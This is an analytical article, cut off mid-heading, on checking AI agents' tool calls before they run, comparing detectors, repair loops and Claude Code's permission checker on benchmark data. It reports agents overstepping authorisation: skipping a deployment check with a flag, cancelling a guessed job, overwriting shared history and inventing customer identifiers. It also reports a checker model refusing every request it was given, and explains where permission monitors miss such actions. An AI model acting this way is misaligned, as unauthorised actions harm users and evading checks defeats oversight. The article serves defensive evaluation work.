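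IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks with moderate demands on speed and cost. Its much smaller 38-million-parameter model is faster but only detects hate, abuse and profanity. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research reports that shrinking an 8B Granite Guardian to 5B by removing layers sped it up by 1.4 times with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy does seem to drop on tool calls, where the 5B version scored 0.61 and the earlier 8B version scored 0.64.

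Letting a wrong call run also wastes tokens. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that agents that recovered from a hallucinated call used a median of 22,400 tokens before retrying with correct information. In 30% of cases, the agents never retried. If a checker catches 79% of wrong calls and each catch saves 22,400 tokens, writing a 1,111-token critique for every call saves tokens overall when more than about 6% of calls are wrong. This rough estimate ignores false alarms and the tokens the checker reads. For a bank, the money lost in a misdirected transfer matters far more than the tokens.

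With coding agents, a checker that reads only the request, the tool definitions and the call will also miss errors that depend on the state of the agent's environment. More than 85% of the 9,595 hallucinated calls in *StateMirror* rested on wrong assumptions about files or about names available in Python. The checker can't tell from the text of a call whether a file exists, but an ordinary program can look for the file before the call runs.

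## Sending rejected calls back for repair: experiments on customer-service agents

When a detector stops a transfer to Anna Keller, the customer still wants her to get the money. The software can return the call to the model with a note on what looks wrong and let it try again before anything runs. One of the small trained checkers could judge the call, but most experiments on repair use a general-purpose model or fixed rules.

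Researchers have tested sending rejected calls back for repair mainly in simulated customer-service conversations, with widely varying results. One rule-based system raised the success rate by 24 percentage points in one setting and lowered it by 14 in another. Checking only the calls that change something has the best support so far.

### Simulated customers and the pass^k score

Most of these experiments use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. In each task, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as rebooking a flight. The agent under test gets the company's rules and tools that read or change a database. After the conversation, the benchmark compares the database with the expected result. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also take actions, such as switching off airplane mode on a phone.

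The score covers whole conversations, so it doesn't show how many individual calls were wrong. It is usually given as pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the attempts:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

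An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 50%, a pass^3 of 25% and a pass^4 of 0. A higher *k* is a stricter test, which suits a bank where thousands of customers make the same request.

Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. In one task, the expected solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. A checker that correctly blocked the certificate would make the agent fail the task.

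The faults have a large effect on scores. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists the model at 51.6% on all 50 tasks, while HAL's page for the 26 remaining tasks lists it at 67.7%.

### SPARC: rules, judges and conversions

IBM's SPARC examines a call just before it runs. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe three kinds of check:

- Fixed rules carry out a schema check, which also rejects unknown arguments.
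- One or more language models judge whether the tool is appropriate, whether each value has a basis in the conversation, whether its format is right, and whether the agent has met the call's prerequisites.
- A conversion step finds values in the wrong unit or format, such as a date or currency, and converts them to what the tool expects.

When SPARC rejects a call, it returns the type of problem, the evidence and a suggested correction. For example, if a transfer uses an account number that appears nowhere in the conversation, SPARC might report this and suggest looking up the payee. The agent then writes a new call.

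Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge. According to the component's documentation, AgentToolkit's *SPARC*, the test used only the fixed rules and two judge prompts, one for invented values and one for breaches of the agent's constraints. It did not include the conversion step.

| Measure | Without SPARC | With SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.470 | 0.485 |
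| pass^2 | 0.357 | 0.380 |
| pass^3 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| pass^4 | 0.260 | 0.300 |

### What three extra successes can show

The four scores fit 50 tasks with four attempts each, or 200 conversations. On that basis, pass^1 rose because 97 conversations succeeded instead of 94. The formula for pass^k also makes it possible to work out how many tasks the agent solved once, twice and so on:

| Successes in four attempts | Tasks without SPARC | Tasks with SPARC |
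|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |

Wright and colleagues point out that the gain grows with *k*, and conclude that SPARC helps most in near misses, where a rejected first proposal leads to a better one. The counts are compatible with that, but the improvement in pass^4 amounts to only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Based on the counts, the difference in pass^1 has a standard error of about 3.3 points even if the tasks stay the same, more than twice the observed gain of 1.5 points. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm. Almost half of the tasks also have known faults.

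SPARC's gains in other settings were just as small. With GPT-4o Mini as the agent and GPT-4o as the judge, pass^1 rose from 0.175 to 0.185. The documentation lists a 300% improvement in pass^4 for this pair, a rise from one task to four. Mistral Large gained one or two points, depending on how many steps it could take. Improvement in every setting is mildly encouraging, but all the settings use the same 50 tasks.

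SPARC looks stronger as a detector. On 1,500 BFCL requests, each with a correct and a wrong call, a version using Llama 4 Maverick classified 84% of one kind correctly and 92% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88. The latest Granite Guardian scored 0.79 on IBM's version of this test. But each SPARC check took 2.5 seconds, and it's unclear from the documentation which rate belongs to the wrong calls. If 80 of 1,000 calls are wrong, SPARC would flag about 75 correct calls if the 92% rate is for correct calls, or about 144 if the 84% rate is.

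The documentation also reports 94% precision, 91% recall and 87% accuracy on multi-turn BFCL calls. These figures are consistent only if about 90% of the test calls were in the class SPARC had to detect and it misjudged about half of the rest. If that class is wrong calls, SPARC flagged roughly half of the correct calls, and its precision was high mostly because the agent's calls were nearly always wrong.

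### Cleanlab's trust scores

Cleanlab, which sells a service for scoring model outputs, tested its own product on τ²-bench. In *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, Huang and Mueller (2025) used a system built on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to score every output of a GPT-5 agent, both tool calls and messages to the customer. The system also generated explanations of why an output looked doubtful. Huang and Mueller tried two responses to a low score.

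The first was to hand the conversation to a human employee. The second was to regenerate the output by giving the agent its original input again, along with the rejected output, a warning and the explanation. The new output replaced the original only if it scored higher; otherwise the original went ahead. This rule limits the damage from a bad revision, but it also lets some rejected calls run.

Huang and Mueller report that both responses helped in all three domains (airline, retail and telecom), cutting failure rates "by up to 50%". The 50% figure is a vendor's best case, so it gives little idea of the usual benefit. Its meaning also depends on which response produced it, because the failure rate means something different for each.

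When the system escalates conversations to employees, Huang and Mueller count failures only among the conversations the agent keeps. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 conversations, and the system escalates 30, including 13 that would have failed. The agent then fails in 7 of the remaining 70, so its failure rate drops from 20% to 10%. But it now completes 63 requests instead of 80, and employees have 30 more conversations to handle. A bank may well want that trade, but it needs to know how many conversations will be escalated. Huang and Mueller also write that lower thresholds reduced failures more, but their method should do the reverse because a lower threshold escalates fewer conversations.

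For regeneration, the failure rate covers every conversation, so an improvement means that the agent helped more customers. Huang and Mueller illustrate it with three cases:

- The agent looked up several orders at once, although its instructions allowed one call at a time. The revision kept only the first lookup.
- It was about to fetch a customer's details without needing them. The revision asked what the customer wanted to do with the order.
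- A customer wanted a wool overcoat or a peacoat, and the agent began looking up a fleece jacket. The revision explained that there were no coats and offered the fleece jackets.

The original agent failed all three tasks, while the version with revisions succeeded. Part of that could be luck, since an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without help. All three rejected calls were lookups, so running them would not have changed the database.

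Scoring every output also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs and each conversation has 15 outputs, it will interrupt about 26% of conversations in which the agent makes no mistakes (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

### Which mistakes ruin a conversation

Amazon's SABER reduces that overhead by checking only calls that change something, such as a cancellation or a refund. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether these calls deserve the extra attention. They compared each agent's run with a successful reference run and counted the missing and surplus calls, separately for state-changing and read-only calls. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each additional difference affected the odds of success.

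The table gives the odds ratios. A value of 1 means no effect, and 0.13 means that each difference multiplies the odds of success by 0.13.

| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, read-only | Retail, state-changing | Retail, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

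Suppose a GPT-5 airline run has a 70% chance of success. One state-changing call too many or too few lowers that chance to 23%, while one difference in the read-only calls lowers it to 69%.

The benchmark's scoring builds in some of this contrast. τ-bench compares databases at the end of a run, so an extra cancellation nearly always causes a failure, while an extra lookup can't alter the database. The regression also uses only the number of calls, not their arguments. A run that sends one transfer to DE-4417 instead of DE-4471 has the right number of transfers and a difference of zero. So the analysis supports checking state-changing calls because their effects last, but it doesn't measure how much harm invented arguments do.

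### What SABER adds before a risky call

State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps. For these calls, SABER uses a second model to rewrite the proposed call in plain language and ask the customer to confirm it. It also gives the agent a short reminder of the relevant rules and tool requirements. Throughout the conversation, SABER replaces older parts with summaries and retrieves those relevant to the customer's latest message.

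Cuadron and colleagues also corrected the faulty tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. On these tasks, the average success rates over three runs were:

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

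The weakest agent gained by far the most. The two agents that already succeeded in more than 80% of the retail tasks changed so little on those tasks that the differences could be noise.

To see which safeguard was responsible, the team tested them separately with Qwen3:

| Safeguards | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder only | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Confirmation only | 68.7% | 80.5% |
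| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

On the airline tasks, each safeguard raised the score by about 10 points, and the gains added up when both were used. In retail, either one alone did slightly better than both together. The reminder affects what the agent writes and doesn't judge the result, so it isn't a detector. Roughly half of the airline gain therefore came from giving the agent better instructions at the right time. A bank could try that first because it doesn't interrupt anyone.

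The confirmation results depend on the simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4 plays this role with the task's goal in its instructions, and it answers every question. Real people may approve requests without reading them.

### Checking changes against the records

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to check whether a change is right, whereas SABER asks the customer. The system stores the result of every successful lookup in a ledger, a structured set of records that it adds to the agent's prompt at each turn. Before a state-changing call runs, fixed rules compare it with the ledger. In retail, for example, an order must belong to the customer, a returned order must have already arrived, and a refund must go to a payment method in the records.

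A call that passes the checks runs unchanged. If a call breaks a rule, the system either returns it to the agent along with the rule it broke or refuses the action. The checks need no extra model calls, but developers have to write the rules for each domain. Uddin and colleagues wrote 10 for airline tasks, 12 for retail, 6 for telecom and none for telehealth, a fourth domain from a related benchmark.

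The table gives pass^1 with an ordinary agent and then with LedgerAgent:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth (ledger only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% → 74.0% | 57.5% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 15.0% → 25.0% |
| GLM-5 | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 20.0% → 27.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% → 63.0% | 33.6% → 58.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

Scores rose in telehealth even though nothing checked the calls there, so keeping the records in view seems to help on its own. Telehealth has only 20 tasks, but the result suggests that the rules may not account for all of the gains in airline and retail.

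On the telecom tasks, pass^1 fell for all three models, although pass^4 rose for GLM-5 and MiniMax. One possible reason for the drop is that the customer can change settings in these tasks. The ledger updates only when the agent looks something up, so its records can be out of date by the time the agent relies on them.

For the bank, such a rule could require `to_account` to appear in a payee record that the agent has retrieved. This would always stop an invented number, but it would let through the number of the next person on the list, because that number is in the records too.

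### Letting lookups run and holding changes

In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine selective checking with repair by a stronger model. In their system, SpecAgent, which came out in October 2026, a 4-billion-parameter model conducts the conversation and runs its own lookups, but stops at the first call that would change something. A 397-billion-parameter model then reads the steps since the last checkpoint, accepts those before the first bad one, and usually writes the replacement itself.

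In Wang and colleagues' example, the customer wants a refund, but the small model drafts an exchange. The large model accepts the lookups that come before the exchange and replaces the exchange with a refund.

| τ²-bench domain | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Retail | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between SpecAgent and the large model runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points in airline and from −4.7 to +2.9 in retail. SpecAgent took about half the time or less, averaging 126 seconds per airline conversation instead of 305. It did less well on long business workflows, where the small model was much weaker, with success rates of 6.8% for the small model, 10.5% for SpecAgent and 15.2% for the large model.

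SpecAgent is designed mainly to save computing time, and its results don't show how many hallucinated calls it caught. Its retail ablations are still useful for deciding what to check. Having the large model also review replies, or every batch of lookups, more than tripled its calls and lowered the success rate. Success also fell, to 82.5%, when the reviewer accepted only the exact step it would have taken itself. Many tasks have several valid solutions, and a strict reviewer rejects some of them.

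Checking fewer steps also causes fewer false alarms. At the same 2% false-alarm rate as before, checking two changes in a conversation would interrupt about 4% of correct conversations, compared with 26% for checking all 15 outputs.

SpecAgent accepts a run of six lookups without consulting the large model, so a bad lookup can go unreviewed. The wrong Anna Keller's record could already be in the accepted history when the transfer comes up for review.

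### How a false alarm spoils a correct run

Returning a correct call for repair can do more damage than blocking it, because the agent may replace it with a wrong call that then runs. If the system blocks the correct call, the customer at least finds out that nothing has happened.

In *Reinforced Agent*, Apple researchers Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had a second model review GPT-4o's calls before execution. They report that the best reviewer, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3 to 1.

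That ratio is misleading when most calls are correct. Suppose 910 of 1,000 calls are right, which is about GPT-4o's rate on the BFCL requests that need a tool. At the reported rates, the reviewer would fix 33 calls and spoil 106, and accuracy would fall from 91% to 84%. The reviewer would help only if more than 24% of the original calls were wrong. But measured accuracy on those requests rose slightly, from 90.9% to 91.8%, so Ta and colleagues' description of the two percentages can't be right. The percentages may cover only some of the requests. A developer should compare the number of calls the reviewer fixes with the number it spoils.

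One cause of the false alarms was that an early reviewer rejected valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, although no call has results before it runs. It returned calls for needless revision in 23% of cases, and adding an explicit instruction cut that to 8%.

On τ²-bench, review raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%, but the whole gain came from telecom, where the rate rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. The rates for airline and retail each fell slightly. The average conversation grew from 159 to 384 seconds.

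Checks written as code can also raise false alarms. In Yin, Chen and colleagues' *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to accept valid solutions to a task and reject invalid ones. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Those written by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, rejected 95% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of valid ones. Across the models, the share of valid solutions accepted ranged from 21% to 70%.

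For a banking task about keeping a credit-card customer, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program with a list of permitted tools, meant to stop unrelated changes. The list omitted `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, a read-only query that the task allows, so the program rejected all nine valid test solutions, which all included it. The model had never confirmed that a complete valid solution would pass. Its own trial solution omitted the query, and the model had used up its budget for running tests.

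These programs judge whole solutions, so their error rates don't apply to checks on single calls. But if a bank used the same list to check its assistant's calls, it would reject the query every time. The assistant would then either repeat a correct call or drop a legitimate step, and it would be more likely to drop the step if the critique described the query as an unsupported change. Checking only state-changing calls would have avoided this mistake, as long as the check classified the query as read-only.

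Most of these faults would be easy to detect in advance. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Running one known valid solution through such a program would expose it. Finding narrower faults takes several valid solutions that reach the goal in different ways.

### When another attempt can't help

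A critique can help an agent correct a call only if the agent can find the right information. In an example from Cleanlab's tutorial *Scoring the trustworthiness of Tool Calls*, a customer asks for the status of an order "under my id" and gives an email address. The model puts the address in `order_id`, and the call gets a trust score of 0.133 out of 1. The agent doesn't have the order number and none of its tools searches by email, so it has to ask the customer for the number.

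An agent under pressure to finish a task may invent information it lacks. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail customer who wants to change a delivery address but hesitates to share any identifying information. The agent, which had no checker, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted these details, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Invented identifiers were by far the most common violation on retail tasks by GPT-OSS-20B, one of the paper's two models.

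They then added a step in which the same model checked each action and could send it back up to three times in a turn. In one airline conversation, the agent tried to change a flight without confirming who the customer was. The checker rejected the call, and the agent then asked for identification and completed the task.

Overall, the checks made little difference to success rates. GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on the airline tasks was 22.7% without a checker, 25.3% with a general one and 23.3% with one that also had the company's rules. Across both models and domains, the checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked ones.

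Sah and colleagues attribute this to agents that can't recover after a rejection, but their figures only partly support that. Conversations with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, versus 21.3% for those with neither, so most of the failures probably come from agents that were already weak.

After more than 95% of rejections, the agent's next proposal was acceptable. In 28 conversations, the checker rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those conversations ended in success. If the second call has the same fault as the first, a third attempt is probably a waste of time.

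The right response therefore depends on where the missing information is:

| Problem with the transfer | Where the answer is | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is 2,500, but the customer wrote 250 | In the conversation | Return the call with the mismatch |
| The account number has no source | In the payee list, which the agent can read | Have the agent look it up and write a new call |
| There are two payees called Anna Keller | Only the customer knows | Ask the customer |
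| The transfer is over the daily limit | No new value would make it valid as requested | Refuse it or pass it to an employee |

A system that allows retries also needs a safe way to stop when they all fail. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the third rejected proposal ran anyway so that the conversation could continue. That is harmless in a simulation, but a bank's software should hold a transfer if every attempt has been rejected.

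## Blocking or asking a person: the permission checker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a language model reads the riskier tool calls before they run and can reject them. After three rejections in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode in March 2026 as a preview on a single plan, and it became the default on several plans in August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode.

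In Anthropic's own tests, the checker blocked very few harmless calls but missed about one in six dangerous actions. Testers who approved commands by hand missed about six in seven. Both results are about dangerous commands, which only partly overlap with hallucinated calls. If the agent has picked the wrong item from a list, asking the user which item they meant usually helps more than asking for approval.

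### Where harmful and hallucinated calls overlap

The checker is meant to stop actions that would do damage or go beyond what the user authorised. Many of these actions contain no invented value. In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skips that check. The command and the flag were both real, but nobody had authorised their use. A call that opens the wrong log file may contain an invented file name, but it changes nothing and never reaches the checker.

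In the clearest overlap, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. A schema check would pass this call because the job exists. The mistake is the same kind as paying the next person on the list of payees. Auto mode blocks the call because the user never identified the job, which might belong to someone else.

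In these cases, the checker's general instruction is to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to tidy up some branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

Most calls never reach the checker. Claude Code sorts them like this:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do commands the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
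2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since the user can review them in the project's version history.
3. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast first stage. The checker answers with a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags a call, the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason before deciding. The system can reuse most of the processing from the first stage, which keeps the second one cheap.
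5. If the second stage also objects, the call doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal with the reason and looks for a safer approach.

After three consecutive refusals or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The limit of 20 works only because false alarms are rare. With the first stage alone, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls, an agent that made no mistakes would reach the limit after about 235 calls. With both stages, the rate is 0.4%, and the same agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 calls.

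### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% (about 850 of 10,000) | 0.4% (about 40 of 10,000) |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% of 52 | 17% of 52 (about 9) |

The second stage releases about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught.

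Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 calls the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is worth having unless a miss is more than roughly 800 times as bad as a false alarm. In Claude Code a false alarm usually leads to one retry, so the trade looks sensible for ordinary programming, though deleting a production database could easily be worse than 800 retries.

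The miss rate, unlike the false-alarm rate, comes from a small sample. If the checker missed 9 of 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need around 200 cases to halve that range. The 6.6% figure also doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

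The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so its miss rate may look better than it would on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the checker accepts the request as permission. To fix this, Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

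### A checker that can't see where a value came from

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, mainly for security.

Suppose the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. In one session, the agent has looked up the user's jobs and found only abc123. In another, it ran the same lookup, ignored the result and made up the ID. The checker receives the same text in both sessions, so it has no basis for allowing the first call and blocking the second. Anthropic acknowledges and accepts this limitation.

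Hiding the source of a value made Ma and colleagues' checkers worse than guessing, but Anthropic's checker did worse on the dangerous actions when it was given both the agent's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the longer text is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more room to influence the verdict. Because Anthropic added both at once, the test doesn't show what effect tool results alone would have.

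Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in an independent experiment, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task has a reference list of the items the agent may change, and an action that affects anything else counts as out of scope. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). The difference in how often it blocked the two kinds of action was not statistically significant.

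These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, largely because the benchmark deliberately leaves out necessary information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. A typical request asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, which no checker could have inferred. The rates therefore measure how the checker performs when a request doesn't specify which actions are allowed, and they are poor estimates of how often it fails in ordinary use.

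Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as the owner and the environment, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% baseline comes from repeating the original test, which had first given 54%. Over three passes, the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, so the verdict on any one call depends partly on chance.

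A checker that cannot read tool results can miss out-of-scope job cancellations, because a cancellation command usually contains only an identifier and the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier lookup. In a common test with nine models as checkers, the added sentence alone did not help, and the checkers missed 60% of these cancellations. When they could also read the tool results, they missed 4%. Without the added sentence, reading tool results did not reduce misses across all types of action combined. The checkers missed 58% without the results and 62% with them.

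A checker therefore needs both the rule and the facts to apply it to. At a bank, the rule might be that transfers go only to the payee the customer named, and the fact would be the lookup result that links Anna Keller to DE-4471. The nine-model test used a checking procedure modelled on Qwen Code's. Claude Code's checker also receives no tool results, but the exact rates may not apply to it.

Software may be able to give the checker the facts without showing it every tool result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker now receives the current status of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Software could look up a job's owner in the same way and pass on only that fact.

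Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for a lack of better information. When Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded checks to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1. But the model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On 224 permitted actions from other tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

A checker designed around harm can also approve a call that it rates as poorly authorised. Codex's checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added sentences, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually with the explanation that the effect was small or reversible. A bank using such a checker might block a wrong transfer of 25,000 euros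 but approve one of 25 euros.

The added sentence helped most before any checking took place. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code's share of correct final results rose from 25% to 94%. With the original requests, Claude Code had proposed out-of-scope actions in 38% of those that gave only a range of tickets, and in none of those that named their target. However, Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the reference answers, and real users won't always know or remember every limit.

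### How carefully people read approval prompts

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. Anthropic introduced the checker partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March figures and 97% according to its August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. Users' other choices are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

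To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic then had the auto mode checker judge the same commands.

The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many only one of them stopped, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table:

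| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so a tired person is a weak backup for the checker.

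Testers became less attentive as they saw more prompts. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but there are good reasons not to assume it holds everywhere. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. The study also measured only whether reviewers stopped dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March test measured the false-alarm rate of an earlier version of the checker, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

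The commands were also obviously dangerous, while a hallucinated call usually looks normal. To reject "cancel job abc123", a reviewer has to know that the right job is abc132. A paid tester would have little chance of knowing that, but a developer might recognise their own job. A bank customer who confirms a single transfer knows how much they meant to send and to whom, and hasn't just clicked through 50 other prompts. That customer could do much better than 13.6%, but we can't tell from this study how much better.

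People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. They may read plans more closely than commands because a plan describes the goal in terms they care about, and because they see fewer plans. But rejecting a draft plan is also a natural way to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't necessarily reflect closer reading.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

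Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment measured people who were approving prompts out of habit, so it doesn't contradict this advice. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every command.

### Asking which job instead of asking for approval

With an approval prompt, the user has to spot a mistake in a call the agent has already written, while a clarifying question lets the user supply the value the agent lacks. A user can reflexively answer yes to "Cancel job abc123?" but not to "Which job do you want to cancel?" Claude Code's auto mode can approve a command on the user's behalf, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no mode automatically approves the tool the agent uses to ask the user a question.

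Decision theory has a standard measure for comparing these options, the value of information. It is the expected result if the agent gets an answer before acting, minus the expected result if it acts now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language-model agents, which ask only if the value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose the user has three jobs running, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that they mean the training run, 30% the test run and 10% the data export. Cancelling the right job scores 1, cancelling a wrong one scores −9, and interrupting the user scores −0.1. The table covers the case where the user answers "which job?" correctly.

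| What the agent does | Right job cancelled | Wrong job cancelled | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the training run | 60% | 40% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 |
| Asks for approval, and the user catches 13.6% of mistakes | 60% | 35% | 0.6 − 3.1 − 0.1 = −2.6 |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Asks for approval, and the user catches every mistake | 60% | 0% | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Asks which job | 100% | 0% | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

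The rate of 13.6% comes from a test with dangerous commands, so the second row is only an illustration. It shows that an inattentive reviewer is hardly better than no reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer is less useful here than an answer, because rejecting the wrong job doesn't tell the agent which job is right.

A direct answer can also give the identifier a source visible to the checker. If the user replies "abc123" and the software passes the reply to the checker as a user message, the checker can approve the cancellation without seeing the earlier lookup.

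### Choosing a question and knowing when to stop

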